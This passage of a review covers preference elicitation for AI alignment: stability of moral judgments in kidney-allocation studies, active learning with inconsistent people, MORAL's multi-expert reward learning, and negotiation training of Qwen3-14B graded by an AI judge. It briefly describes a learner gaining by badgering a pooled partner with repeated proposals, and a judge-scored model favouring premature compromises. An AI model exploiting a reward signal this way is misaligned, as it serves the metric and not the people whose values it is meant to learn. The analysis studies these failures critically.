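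In the larger study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time in controversial cases. They used a "go back" button in fewer than 2% of the repeated trials, which suggests that they rarely regarded their choices as slips.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger study of the same kind, which analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often in difficult cases. The researchers also trained models to predict people's choices. One method had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and priorities were both relatively unstable than for people whose answers and priorities were both stable. With a fine-tuned GPT-2 language model,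 the difference was 5 points.

It is often unclear which answers an AI system should learn from. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case their earlier answers are a better guide to their values, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Their choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

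Active learning can make this problem worse, because uncertainty rules tend to pick close calls, where people are least consistent. Asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce random variation. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and the three answers are independent, the majority will match it about 95% of the time. But this triples the number of questions and can hide a real change of mind.

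Flanigan and Si propose letting people say that they are undecided. In their simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences accurately. An expert who takes over a negotiation cannot do this, because the game requires a move.

### When chosen questions lose their advantage

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated how an active learner copes with inconsistent people. In most of the simulations, a person scored each case with a weighted sum of its features:

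u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the features, such as a patient's years on the waiting list, and the weights w₁ to w_d show how much each feature matters to the person. The person chose the case with the higher score. After up to 50 questions, the researchers tested how well the learner predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons.

The study tested random questions against two active methods for choosing questions. One selected the comparison closest to the boundary between the two answers, and the other used BALD, which measures disagreement between plausible models.

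| Problem in the simulation | Effect on active learning |
|---|---|
| the person's weights change early, with 5 features | BALD recovers and overtakes random questions, often within 10 to 20 questions |
| the weights change after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 features | both active methods are often no better than random questions, and sometimes worse |
| the learner assumes the wrong kind of scoring rule | the advantage shrinks as the mismatch grows |
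| noise affects the comparison of scores | BALD keeps its advantage, even with a lot of noise |
| the weights vary from question to question | the advantage almost disappears |

A late change of mind is especially harmful in active learning because the learner uses earlier answers to choose its next question. Once those answers are out of date, it keeps asking questions that suit the person's old preferences, whereas randomly chosen questions don't depend on earlier answers.

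The two kinds of noise differ in which answers they affect. Noise in the comparison of scores mostly changes close calls:

choose x over x′ if u(x) − u(x′) + ε > 0

The random term ε rarely affects the choice when one score is much higher than the other. When the weights themselves vary, the person's priorities differ from question to question, which makes a stable set harder to learn.

In the kidney studies, participants' answers were almost perfectly stable in easy cases, which suggests that noise mainly affects close comparisons. BALD handled this kind of noise well. But some participants' priorities also seem to have shifted between sessions, and active learning works less well when priorities change. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues call for experiments that compare active and random questions with human participants. The two kidney studies did not make this comparison, because participants'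 earlier answers did not affect which questions came next.

### Combining experts who disagree

Experts can be consistent and still disagree with one another. In one controversial case in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, 53% of answers favoured one patient and 47% the other.

Pooling experts' answers can backfire in bargaining. Suppose half the experts accept a deal that gives the learner 9 points and them 2, and the other half always refuse it. A partner trained on all their games might accept each proposal with 50% probability. A learner that proposes the deal up to five times would then succeed in 97% of games and average 8.7 points. The combined policy rewards badgering, even though none of the experts thinks people should give in if asked often enough. To avoid this, the partner's network would have to learn that someone who has refused once will usually refuse again.

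Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, keep the experts' values separate. Their method first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from each expert's demonstrations. An agent then trains on a weighted sum of these rewards. To find the weights, it shows one expert two of its own attempts at a task and asks which is better. The method assumes that the expert prefers attempt i to attempt j with this probability:

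P(i over j) = exp(w·rᵢ) / (exp(w·rᵢ) + exp(w·rⱼ))

The list rᵢ contains the reward from each function for attempt i, and w·rᵢ is their weighted sum. After each answer, the method gives more probability to the weights that predicted it. It then looks for a pair of attempts whose comparison should rule out many of the remaining weights, whichever attempt the expert prefers.

This comes closer than the 2021 likelihood rule to asking where values are in doubt. Its flaw is that it also ranks a pair highly when every plausible set of weights treats the pair as a tie. Information gain, a related measure, avoids this. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), which includes a study with human users, cites earlier work in which choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning and easier questions.

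Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two simulated worlds. In Emergency, the agent had 75 steps to fight a fire and escort six lost people. Its built-in reward covered only the fire, so it learned from 50 demonstrations to help people. It then used 25 comparisons to balance the two aims. On average, it saved 5.76 people and scored 40.1 for firefighting. An earlier method that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.62 people but scored only 12.3 for firefighting. That method had neither the demonstrations nor the built-in reward, so the two methods were not tested on equal terms.

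In Delivery, the agent had 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles. One set of demonstrations showed an expert helping people, and the other showed an expert cleaning. Both experts avoided breaking vases. With 25 comparisons per agent, most agents came close to the balance of tasks the researchers had specified. Some also avoided vases while delivering a reasonable number of packages, although vases were not a factor in the comparisons. Agents that put more weight on deliveries broke more vases.

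In another version, the agent had no delivery reward, and the comparisons favoured attempts that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both experts' demonstrations had taught it to avoid them. This supports the idea that demonstrations can convey values that nobody has stated, although the protection depends on every expert sharing the value.

Active questions worked better than random ones in Delivery. The gap between the specified balance and the agent's behaviour narrowed as the agent asked more active questions, while 50 random questions gave a worse result than 25. The error rose sharply when 10% of the answers were random, but even with 30% random answers, active questions did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers.

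These results are weaker evidence about learning from people, because the demonstrations came from other trained agents and the answers from fixed rules. MORAL also relies on one expert to decide how to balance conflicting norms, so someone still has to choose that expert. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that technical methods cannot determine which values an agent should have.

A weighted sum also makes some compromises hard to express. In the bargaining game, 7-6 is the best deal if the learner's points count between one and two times as much as the partner's. If they count more than twice as much, the best deal is 10-0. At exactly twice as much, 10-0, 9-2, 8-4 and 7-6 all tie, so an expert who thought 8-4 was the right balance could not choose weights that made it the single best deal.

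### Making opposing values negotiate

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) use negotiation to align a model. Two copies of the language model Qwen3-14B discuss a dilemma from opposing standpoints, such as minimising cost and maximising quality. One copy learns while the other stays frozen. They have up to seven rounds to agree on a plan, which the learning copy then writes up. Language models generated the 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of standpoints.

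Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, provides the training signal. It determines whether the two sides have agreed and scores the final plan from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", an aim that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A discussion without an agreement scores 0. Training compares eight discussions of the same dilemma and makes the statements in the higher-scoring ones more likely.

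In the 2021 method, an expert shows the partner how to respond, while this judge only grades the result. The judge also applies a standard that the designers wrote in advance, so training with it teaches the model to reach agreements that satisfy a chosen aim but does not reveal what people value.

During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 then compared the models' answers to 100 new dilemmas. When the models sampled their answers with some randomness, GPT-5.2 chose the negotiation-trained model's resolution over the original model's in 63% of comparisons, and over that of a model trained for Collective Agency without negotiation in 73%. The model trained without negotiation won only 42% of its comparisons with the original, often because its proposals were impractical. Negotiation therefore seems to have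 taught the model something that training for Collective Agency alone did not.

However, no people evaluated the answers, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues caution that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which an innocent person is in prison. The trained model's answer was that guiding the client towards a voluntary confession would ensure the prisoner's exoneration. The AI judge called this solution realistic, but if the client refuses to confess, the therapist still has to choose between confidentiality and justice. Scoring every failed negotiation as zero may encourage answers like this, because the model gets no credit for answering that the two values cannot both be satisfied.
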